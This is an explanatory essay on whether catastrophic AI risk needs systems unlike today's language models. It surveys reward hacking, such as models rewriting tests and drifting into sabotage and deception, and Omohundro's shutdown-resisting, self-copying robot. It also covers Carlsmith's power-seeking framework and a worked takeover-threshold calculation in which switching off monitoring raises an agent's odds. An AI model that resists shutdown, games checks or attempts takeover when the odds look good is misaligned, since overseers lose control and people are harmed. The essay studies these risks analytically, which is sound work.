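# Does catastrophic AI risk require a different kind of system from today's AI?

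## How today's systems are made and what the dispute is about

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Most arguments for expecting one describe a hypothetical machine that plans far ahead, has its own aims and outmatches people at nearly everything. But the AI systems in use in 2026, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, grew out of large language models, which are programs that learn to imitate human writing. Experts disagree about whether the arguments apply to these systems, to the ones that will replace them in a few years, or only to something not yet invented.

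One camp holds that today's chatbots are no evidence about the kind of machine it fears. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) complained that when someone brings up machines far more able than people, others respond by listing what language models cannot do. He compared this to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. Nielsen takes no stand there on how close language models are to such machines. Others in the camp go further and expect a text-trained model to stay harmless however large it grows, because they think it does no hidden plotting. Its good behaviour therefore does not reassure them about a machine that would plot.

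Other researchers think the danger is already visible in present models. They can cite experiments like the one in *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. Models that learn to cheat this way can drift into deception and sabotage. Events outside the laboratory also support this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to a growing number of incidents with AI systems that act on their own, and links OpenClaw, a kind of agent that became popular in 2026, to several security and alignment concerns.

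Sceptics reject both lines of thought. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats invented facts, bias and flattery of the user as tractable faults that people misread as early symptoms of a superintelligent agent. It argues that a model that flatters defers too much to people, whereas the theory predicts that it would pursue power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the theory itself. It argues that the standard case for existential risk does not apply to any real-world intelligence because of the frame problem, the difficulty any computation has in working out which of the endless facts about the world are relevant to an action. However, flattery also illustrates the other camps' worry that what people reward can differ from what they want. A model probably flatters because people gave higher marks to answers that pleased them.

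### From imitating text to acting

How much of this dispute is about words depends on what today's models are and how developers make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote at the request of the governments that attended the AI Safety Summit, describes the usual stages of development.

Today's AI systems are built from neural networks, which are very large sets of connected processing units arranged in layers. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person setting them by hand. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake.

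In pretraining, developers collect huge amounts of text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and some harmful content, and split it into short pieces called tokens. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

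Developers call the result a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions like those on an exam paper. To predict text well, it has had to learn grammar, many facts, and patterns in how people argue, plan and lie. But pretraining does not reward the model for the effects of its words on the world, and many people who doubt the classic arguments rely on that point.

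The later stages do reward outcomes. Developers usually begin by training the base model further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark which of two answers they prefer. Developers commonly use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage turns a model that continues text into a polite assistant. *Reward Hacking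 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a variant in which an AI system replaces the human raters.

Human ratings are slow to gather and easy to sway, so for mathematics and programming developers use tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times. A program compares each result with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a pass. Much of what it strengthens is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers. Models trained this way to reason at length solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. The training strengthens methods that pass whether or not they resemble anything a person would write, which is the main reason "it only imitates" no longer fully describes today's models.

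In the last step, developers write ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, without changing its weights. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next action. If a user asks for a fix to a program that crashes, the model might open the file, change a line, run the program, read the new error message and try something else, perhaps forty times. The model and scaffolding together form an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome and adjusts when obstructed. Without this loop, the same model answers one message and stops.

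### Reward hacking and misalignment

The scores above are all proxies. Raters' approval stands in for a good answer, and a passed test stands in for a working program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes reward hacking to this use of proxies, which reduces a rich set of human values to a single number or a pass-or-fail verdict.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that "appear successful under the evaluation signal while violating the intended objective". For example, a coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that anything passes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small training environment in which a model has this choice, since it can edit both its solution and the file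 that checks the solution. A model can cheat this way without malice or a secret plan. *Countdown-Code* attributes such cheating to structural incentives and a badly specified goal, and distinguishes it from scheming, which presupposes deception in the service of some goal.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats, which no one had intended. One user reported a message in which the chatbot claimed it could blackmail, hack and expose them.

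The example also shows that "misalignment" is a loose term. The chatbot counts as misaligned under the Safety Report's definition, which requires only a tendency to behave against people's intentions. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model had any aim in making the threats or was continuing the conversation in the style of the many stories about menacing computers. People who see danger in present models and people who see none often disagree on this question after looking at the same transcript.

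A system can also become misaligned without cheating. The Safety Report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

### How the dispute arose

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility of losing control of machines, decades before anyone could build one that posed this risk. By the time the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the worry had become a body of argument about an imagined optimiser, a machine that has a goal and searches for the actions that best achieve it. According to these arguments, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and most goals give a machine reason to seek survival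 and resources. Nobody knew how such a machine would work inside, and the arguments were meant to apply however it worked.

Then the most capable AI systems turned out to be language models, which are trained to predict text. They picked up a great deal of human common sense and showed little sign of a single overriding goal. Some readers of the older work concluded that its picture of AI had been wrong, while others concluded that language models were not the kind of AI it had described. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position in between in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He faults the most pessimistic writers for mistaking a vague conceptual argument about incentives for proof, but he still thinks powerful AI is dangerous and that the danger is close.

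### Four meanings of "a different kind of system"

Someone who says that catastrophe requires a different kind of system may mean a system with a different training method, goal structure, or level of ability relative to humans, or one in a different situation. A system can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others, but people in the dispute often conflate them.

A different training method would mean dropping the imitation of human text or making it a minor part of training. The boundary between such a method and today's training is not clear. The Safety Report notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, so a claim that "language models are safe" has to specify which stages it covers. A developer might also remove some limitation with a modest design change and still call the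 product a language model. Outsiders could easily miss the change, because the public knows little about how companies train their most advanced models, especially those they use only in-house.

Today's agents and the imagined optimiser differ in their goals and in how long they keep them. An agent today gets its goal from a user's plain-language instruction, and the goal normally ends with the task. The imagined optimiser keeps the same aims in every situation and always tries to advance them. An agent with long-term memory and a standing assignment to raise a company's profits would fall between the two.

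People outside the field usually think of a different kind of system in terms of its ability relative to humans. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the Safety Report judged that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but at levels too low to do it. Whether more ability makes a different *kind* of system is partly a matter of taste. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a few more years of exponential progress would bring AI "better than humans at essentially everything", though he grants that the progress may not continue. If it does, the AI described in the old arguments may be a later version of a product people already pay for.

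The situation covers what a system can access, how many copies are running, and how much authority people have given it. The Safety Report notes that an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The situation can also change how a system behaves. According to the Singapore Consensus, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models are when they operate as chatbots, so a test of the chatbot is a poor guide to the agent. The finding is about compliance with harmful requests and is not evidence about whether models have aims of their own.

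Once these senses are separated, some positions that seem opposed are compatible, and some allies disagree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned of extinction for many years, thinks catastrophic risk requires a system with greater abilities than today's, but not one built by a different method. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) attributes the danger to superintelligence and expects human extinction if researchers build it with anything like the field's current methods and understanding. MIRI also expects the system's goals to change as a consequence of its greater ability, because a superintelligent system would very likely be goal-oriented and very likely have the wrong goals.

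Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, agrees with MIRI in focusing on superhuman systems, which he distinguishes from those now in wide use. He says it makes no difference to him whether superhuman systems come from language models or another approach. But he does not think a system needs goals of its own to be catastrophic. He fears the power it would give whoever directs it, so a perfectly obedient system controlled by a doomsday cult would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Showing that machines will never develop their own aims would therefore not reassure him at all, though it would remove most of MIRI's case.

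People who expect text-trained models to stay harmless at any size think a catastrophically dangerous system would have to differ from today's in training method, goals and ability, and they treat these as a single difference. They argue that whatever keeps a language model from hidden long-range planning also keeps it from inventing new fields of science, so a laboratory that removes the limit on invention will also remove the limit on planning. Some of their critics reply that the planning could come from scaffolding around a model like today's, with the reasoning written out in ordinary language that people could read. Such a system would differ greatly from today's in goal structure and situation but hardly at all in training, and it would call for quite different precautions.

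The Safety Report lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system is capable of undermining control, it is disposed to use that capability, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. The list does not include training method, which matters only insofar as it affects one of these conditions. Systems that meet the first two, and so are able and disposed to disempower humanity, may be called the dangerous class, however they were made.

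## The properties that would set a dangerous system apart

The definition of the dangerous class does not specify which features would make a system able and disposed to disempower humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the most exact list: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls systems with all three APS systems. The list does not include language, neural networks or any method of training.

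### Capability, planning and awareness

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Chess would not count, because winning at it gives nobody much power. The system can consist of many smaller ones, as long as together they need almost no human help with the tasks, and it can be worse than people at plenty of other things. Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose. He treats it as roughly necessary for a system to be a threat, and accepts that some systems above it would threaten no one. He knew of no good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted that one exists.

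Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, qualifies because it works out where different moves would lead and chooses between them on that basis. A thermostat does not qualify, because it reacts to the temperature without such a model. A language model that writes a good business plan on request does not necessarily qualify either, because it would also have to choose its words for their effects. Carlsmith thought that a text predictor like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might conceivably plan in this sense while writing, and that readers might be unable to tell.

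He requires little else here. The system's goals need not be simple, long-term or constant, and it can have no goals at all until a user gives it a task. Nor does it have to search through its options by an explicit procedure, as long as it comes close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour correctly by treating it as a planner. An APS system could therefore be an assistant that plans only while it works on an assignment, very unlike the optimiser with one fixed aim that older arguments imagined.

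Strategic awareness requires a model of the world broad and accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. A chatbot that discusses its own shutdown fluently passes only if it also uses that knowledge in choosing what to do.

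This last property is hard to measure, and some writers substitute a simpler one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument as a shorter set of claims, replaces it with situational awareness, meaning that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a test of situational awareness in which the prompt tells the model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Passing this test shows much less than Carlsmith requires, since a model can apply the fact that it is a machine without any understanding of what it could do with control of a data centre.

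Carlsmith's list doesn't include a harmful motive, so an APS system could have exactly the same goals as its owner. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith urges his audience to judge separately whether AI agents will ever be powerful enough to disempower humanity and whether they would choose to. Someone who finds the first claim silly can still agree that, if it were true, the second would be frightening. The three properties describe a system whose motives would matter a great deal. Carlsmith expects harmful motives because power helps with most objectives.

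### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used the definition in an argument that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
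| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | The system |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | The world |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | The system, partly the world |
| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Both |
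| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | The world |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The value of what is lost |

The last column is a judgement, and some rows could be classified either way. Whether engineers can build an APS system is a question about the system, while whether anyone has a strong reason to build one depends on the economy. Carlsmith has 20 per cent doubt about that second point because collections of specialised tools, or networks that do no real planning, may do the valuable work just as well.

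The premise about alignment depends on more than the system itself. Carlsmith counts a system as aligned in practice if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it will encounter in use. The same system could therefore meet this standard in a closely monitored office but not when free to act on the internet. The premise also depends on what buyers find attractive. Carlsmith leaned against it partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, and partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

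The two premises about damage depend heavily on how people respond. A trillion-dollar disaster would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. He also saw a very large gap between a trillion-dollar disaster and the loss of all human control. To take all control from humans, a system would have to hide its activities or work in the open with human support. It would also need money, computing power, and either automated factories or people willing to work for it. Scientific work would require laboratories and experiments, which take time.

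The two premises that are mostly about the system multiply to 26 per cent, and the other four multiply to about 20 per cent. On Carlsmith's figures, then, doubts about the world lower the risk estimate slightly more than doubts about the system do. If a reader is certain that APS systems are coming and replaces the 65 per cent with 100, the overall estimate rises only to about 8 per cent.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on these numbers, with good reason. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, made his own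 estimates before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later thought should be nearer 4. He said the difference came from his being more optimistic about possible remedies.

Others objected to the method. One reader who commented on the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* thought 5 per cent was far too confident, since it implies a 95 per cent chance that no such disaster will happen. Long chains of premises tend to produce low totals, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and each extra step lowers the product. Carlsmith acknowledged this and tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5 per cent. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions, so the match is weak evidence that the longer chain hadn't lowered his estimate.

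He also regarded the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios in which one of the premises is false. In one such scenario, a system that lacks some of the three properties seeks power, so he does not claim that catastrophe strictly requires an APS system. He would still worry much less if he learned that none was coming.

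### Superintelligence as a level of ability

Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by Carlsmith, defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition sets a level of ability but doesn't require the system to have motives, plan or act. A machine that answered every question better than any expert and did nothing between questions could meet it.

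A system can therefore fit one definition but not the other. A system that was superb at hacking and strategy but failed at most other work might be an APS system, but it would not be superintelligent. Carlsmith calls this an important difference from Bostrom's notion, because an APS system may lack abilities it would need to win a contest with humanity and may have no way to acquire them. Even an APS system that outperformed every individual expert might lose to large organisations with good technology, including other AI systems still on their side.

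People using the two definitions would also look for different warning signs. Someone using Bostrom's can track how a system compares with humans across many fields. Someone using Carlsmith's must also find out whether the system makes plans, and whether it uses its knowledge of power in making them. High exam scores in every subject would not answer either question.

### How a difference of degree could change behaviour

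All of Carlsmith's properties come in degrees. A system can be slightly or vastly better than the best human hackers, plan two steps ahead or two hundred, and have a crude or detailed understanding of what money and computers would allow it to do. In 2021 he thought existing AI lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. In his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he judged that existing agents already planned, acted on their plans and pursued outcomes in the world, at least weakly. If today's agents have the properties weakly and later ones have them strongly, that raises the question of where a new kind of system would begin.

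One possible answer comes from *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, in which Carlsmith compares such an agent's best plan for taking over with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how much the agent values success, how much it dislikes failure, how likely it thinks success is, how much it objects to what it would have to do to succeed, and how satisfied it is with the alternative. An employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system faces the same considerations on a smaller scale. She might decide not to because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or expects to get caught.

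Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued compliance at 10. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average, so the agent attempts a takeover when *p* is above 10 per cent. If it values compliance at 60 instead, the threshold is 60 per cent. In general, the threshold is (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), where *S*, *F* and *C* are the values of success, failure and compliance.

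Suppose the first agent's chance of success rises from 9 to 11 per cent. At 9 per cent, attempting a takeover is worth 9 and compliance is worth 10, so the agent complies, as it did at 1 per cent. At 11 per cent, an attempt is worth 11, so the agent makes one. Its behaviour changes abruptly, though its motives and design stay the same. Its abilities may not have changed either, because the extra two points could come from a company giving it access to bank accounts or switching off a monitoring system to save money. Tests that an agent passed before a takeover was worth attempting may therefore be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards, and this problem affects all the evidence from present models.

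Whether this is a difference in kind depends on how systems are classified. An agent with a 9 per cent chance of a successful takeover may have the same design as one with an 11 per cent chance, but people living alongside them would have good reason to distinguish them if only the second would make the attempt. The agent was always willing to attempt a takeover at good enough odds, and only the odds changed. A system that already has this willingness can therefore become dangerous without any new invention.

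The other values also change the threshold. If the agent in the first example regards failure as a disaster worth −100, the threshold rises from 10 to 55 per cent. If it instead objects to the lying and theft that a takeover would involve, and this lowers the value of an attempt by 20 whether or not it works, the threshold is 30 per cent. If the objection lowered the value by 90 or more, the agent would not make the attempt at any odds. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by changing what the agent wants, making the alternative more attractive to it, or keeping its chances of success low. Carlsmith calls work on what the agent wants "motivation control" and work on what it can do "option control", and thinks researchers have concentrated too much on extreme versions of each.

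The same arithmetic helps explain why a definition of superintelligence that doesn't mention motives could still alarm people. Much of the classic literature imagines a superintelligent agent with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead over everyone else to dominate the world completely. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of taking over, it will comply only if it values compliance above 95, and nearly any preference for the world after a takeover is enough to make it try. At 5 or 20 per cent, whether it tries depends on the details of its motives. Carlsmith thinks the classic writers neglected these harder cases, and says his own 2021 report somewhat neglected them too.

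### What the threshold takes for granted

The calculation assumes an agent that weighs outcomes by their value and probability and acts on the result. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system doesn't require this. He says that an agentic planner need not be anything like an expected-value maximiser, so an APS system might have no sharp threshold.

The agent must also think of taking over. A person asked to fetch coffee for a friend does not consider seizing world power to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. The agent must then stick to its plan rather than drift to another priority, and it must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help. If the coffee has to arrive within five minutes and world domination takes longer, taking over would not help. Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, because many useful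 tasks are short. But he expects people to want AI for some long tasks too, such as helping a company grow over five years.

Sceptics can object that present models do not meet these conditions. A language model may be able to write a competent plan without planning what it writes. Carlsmith accepts that a model may produce text without predicting the consequences and weighing which it prefers. He adds that ordinary AI training could produce a system with no interest in a 1 per cent chance of taking over the world by lying, stealing and murdering, even if it has a long-term goal that world domination would serve. On that view, agents like the one in the illustration may never appear, or may appear only if developers train them quite differently.

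The objection is stronger for a chatbot that answers one message than for a model inside scaffolding, where each action depends on the result of the last one. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already plan and pursue outcomes weakly, but he finds it harder to say whether they would ever consider a takeover, or whether they care about anything far enough in the future.

A very capable agent might also find a route that its trained refusals don't cover, such as misleading people with a statement that it hasn't learned to treat as a lie. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, though he suspects it may be manageable if developers can reliably instil a long list of prohibitions, including one against taking over.

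Another, simpler difference between present models and the agent in the illustration is that present models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can act differently in identical situations. Such a model might attempt something forbidden once in a thousand runs when it was unlikely to succeed, and more often as its chances improved. Its behaviour would then change gradually, and the early attempts would give people some warning.

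## The argument that a capable mind would pursue its own goals

In setting his threshold, Carlsmith assumes that an agent would gain something by taking over. The argument for this assumption depends on three claims: a sufficiently capable system will pursue goals, those goals need not be ones people would choose, and most goals give an agent a reason to survive and gather resources. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and critics have attacked each on different grounds.

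### Turing's prediction and Omohundro's chess robot

An early version of the worry used none of the three. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) argued only from what machines would be able to do. Thinking machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he expected them to overtake people quickly. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he didn't explain why a machine would want control.

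In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained how each behaviour follows from the goal. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so letting someone switch it off scores very badly by the robot's own standard. More energy and matter would help it play more, and better algorithms would improve every later game. If its goal were changed, its later actions would all serve some other purpose, so it would also protect the goal. Omohundro compared the robot to a book lover who doesn't want an arsonist to talk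 him into burning books.

He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers counteract them. He also admitted exceptions. If designers told the robot to maximise its internal count of games won, it could raise the count without ever playing. An agent might also change its own goals on purpose, for instance by acquiring a taste for revenge and making this known to deter attackers.

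### Whether skill at long tasks amounts to having goals

Omohundro assumed the first claim by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal. In *The Problem*, MIRI tries to defend the claim by arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-oriented way. In MIRI's sense, an AI's behaviour is goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the AI has desires or feelings.

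MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which always plays to win and changes its plan whenever a move blocks it. MIRI thinks anything that completes long, complicated jobs in a surprising world needs the same skill at getting round obstacles and the same disposition to keep going. People who notice that ChatGPT doesn't seem to want anything also tend to notice that it is bad at long projects, such as writing a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing. MIRI believes these two observations are connected. It adds that o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, does more long-term planning than its predecessors and also behaved more tenaciously.

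The same tenacity worries MIRI. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. An attempt to switch the AI off or give it a new goal is an obstacle too.

The argument depends heavily on how far the system's goal extends. A builder may work for a year, through bad weather and late deliveries, to finish a house, but her goal ends when she hands over the keys. The chess program Stockfish plays to win, but it does nothing to stop a user from closing it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, makes this objection to Omohundro's robot. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers gave it to search, so more computing power would never lead it to look for a way to win outside the game.

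That objection holds for Stockfish. It is weaker for an agent that can browse the web, run programs and send messages, because its designers have given it the means to affect much of the world. But MIRI's argument still shows only that a system must keep an aim until the job ends, after which the aim could disappear. That is less reassuring for the long tasks that Carlsmith expects people to want done, because an agent would have plenty of time to encounter people who want to stop it.

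### Consistent preferences and exploitation

Omohundro had another reason to expect capable systems to become more like ideal pursuers of goals, based on a theorem from economics that dates to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. If an agent can compare any two options, has no circular preferences, and treats risks consistently, then one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

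According to Omohundro, an agent that does not behave this way is open to exploitation. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will pay $10 to move to a city she prefers. Starting in Memphis, she pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, and then back to Memphis. She has lost $30 and would make the same trip again. Competitors in business or in nature exploit such weaknesses only when they find them. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all its own weaknesses in advance and remove them, unless that took too many resources, until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory.

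In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah replied that this proves very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Yet the robot isn't trying to control the world. The same reply applies to the traveller. If she enjoys the driving, she has paid $30 for three pleasant trips. Her circling is a loss only if she cares about money and about which city she is in. To conclude that a consistent system will try to control the future, one has to assume that it cares about the future to begin with.

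Defenders of the argument can object that the twitching robot's utility function is contrived, because it is as complicated as the behaviour it describes and can't be used to predict anything. They expect training to produce systems with fairly simple aims about how the world turns out. They may be right, but that is a claim about training that the theorem does not support.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticised a different part of the argument in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. The theorems people cite show that agents whose preferences meet certain conditions behave as if they maximise expected utility. Thornley argued that none of them shows that an agent who violates the conditions must end up with something worse than it could have had. He focused especially on the condition that the agent can compare any two options.

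Suppose someone has offers to work as a lawyer and as a musician, and neither seems better to her. Adding $1,000 a year to the legal salary doesn't make her prefer that job, as it would if she were exactly indifferent, so her preferences have a gap. It seems she could lose money as a result, because she might swap the better-paid legal job for the musician's job, and then swap that for the legal job at the original salary. Thornley's solution is a rule that she should never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the second swap because she has already given up the better-paid legal job. Nobody can exploit her in this way, even though no single utility function describes her preferences. Thornley later suggested using such gaps for safety, by training agents to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.

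In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shares these doubts. He models AI agents as expected-utility maximisers because this is the field's standard assumption, but he is sceptical that optimisation would eliminate every other kind of agent. The appeal to consistency therefore gives little reason to think that ability alone will make a system care about the world's future. MIRI's argument about long tasks is stronger because it doesn't depend on the theorem. Commercial demand also supports it, since customers will pay for agents that finish what they start.

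### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, contradicts many people's assumption that a very capable system would notice if its goal was pointless or cruel, and would drop it. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A mind could be superb at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

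Bostrom found support in David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI could know every fact about ethics and remain unmoved. But Bostrom didn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty needed to fully understand them, or it might have stronger desires that conflict with them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought such preferences irrational. Bostrom argued that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that his planning matters more than his rationality for predicting what he would do.

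The thesis has some minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely.

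Bostrom's separate claim about likelihood was that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That claim made sense when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand, but it is less obvious for systems trained on human text. MIRI still believes a bad outcome is very likely. It argues that most of the goals a superintelligent system could have would be very bad for people, and compares humanity's position to holding a lottery ticket when most tickets lose.

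Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds that the danger depends on how misaligned the goals are. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would not threaten anyone. Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require a system that cared far too little about humans losing control, or wanted something else so much that it outweighed that loss.

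Thorstad doubts that developers will make such a system by accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, whether it would do this, it answered no and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that advanced systems won't need their instructions spelled out like computer code. But MIRI points out that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having human values. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could identify what people would object to, which the orthogonality thesis allows, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if it were running a real laboratory.

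### Why most goals would favour survival and resources

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, his version of Omohundro's drives, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because reaching them would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, without having a drive to file them.

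Bostrom's simplest example is survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future will often be better able to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thought keeping the same goal would matter more than keeping any one copy running. Such an agent might accept the deletion of one copy if another carried on the work. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, adds a preference for speed and direct control. A plan has fewer chances to go wrong if it takes a week rather than a century, or if nobody else makes any important decisions in it.

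A small example shows one way to define "most goals" mathematically. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among *n* outcomes. Its goal is unknown, so we model its reward for each of the *n* + 1 outcomes as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties have zero probability and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is 25 per cent if staying on offers three outcomes, and 1 per cent if it offers 99.

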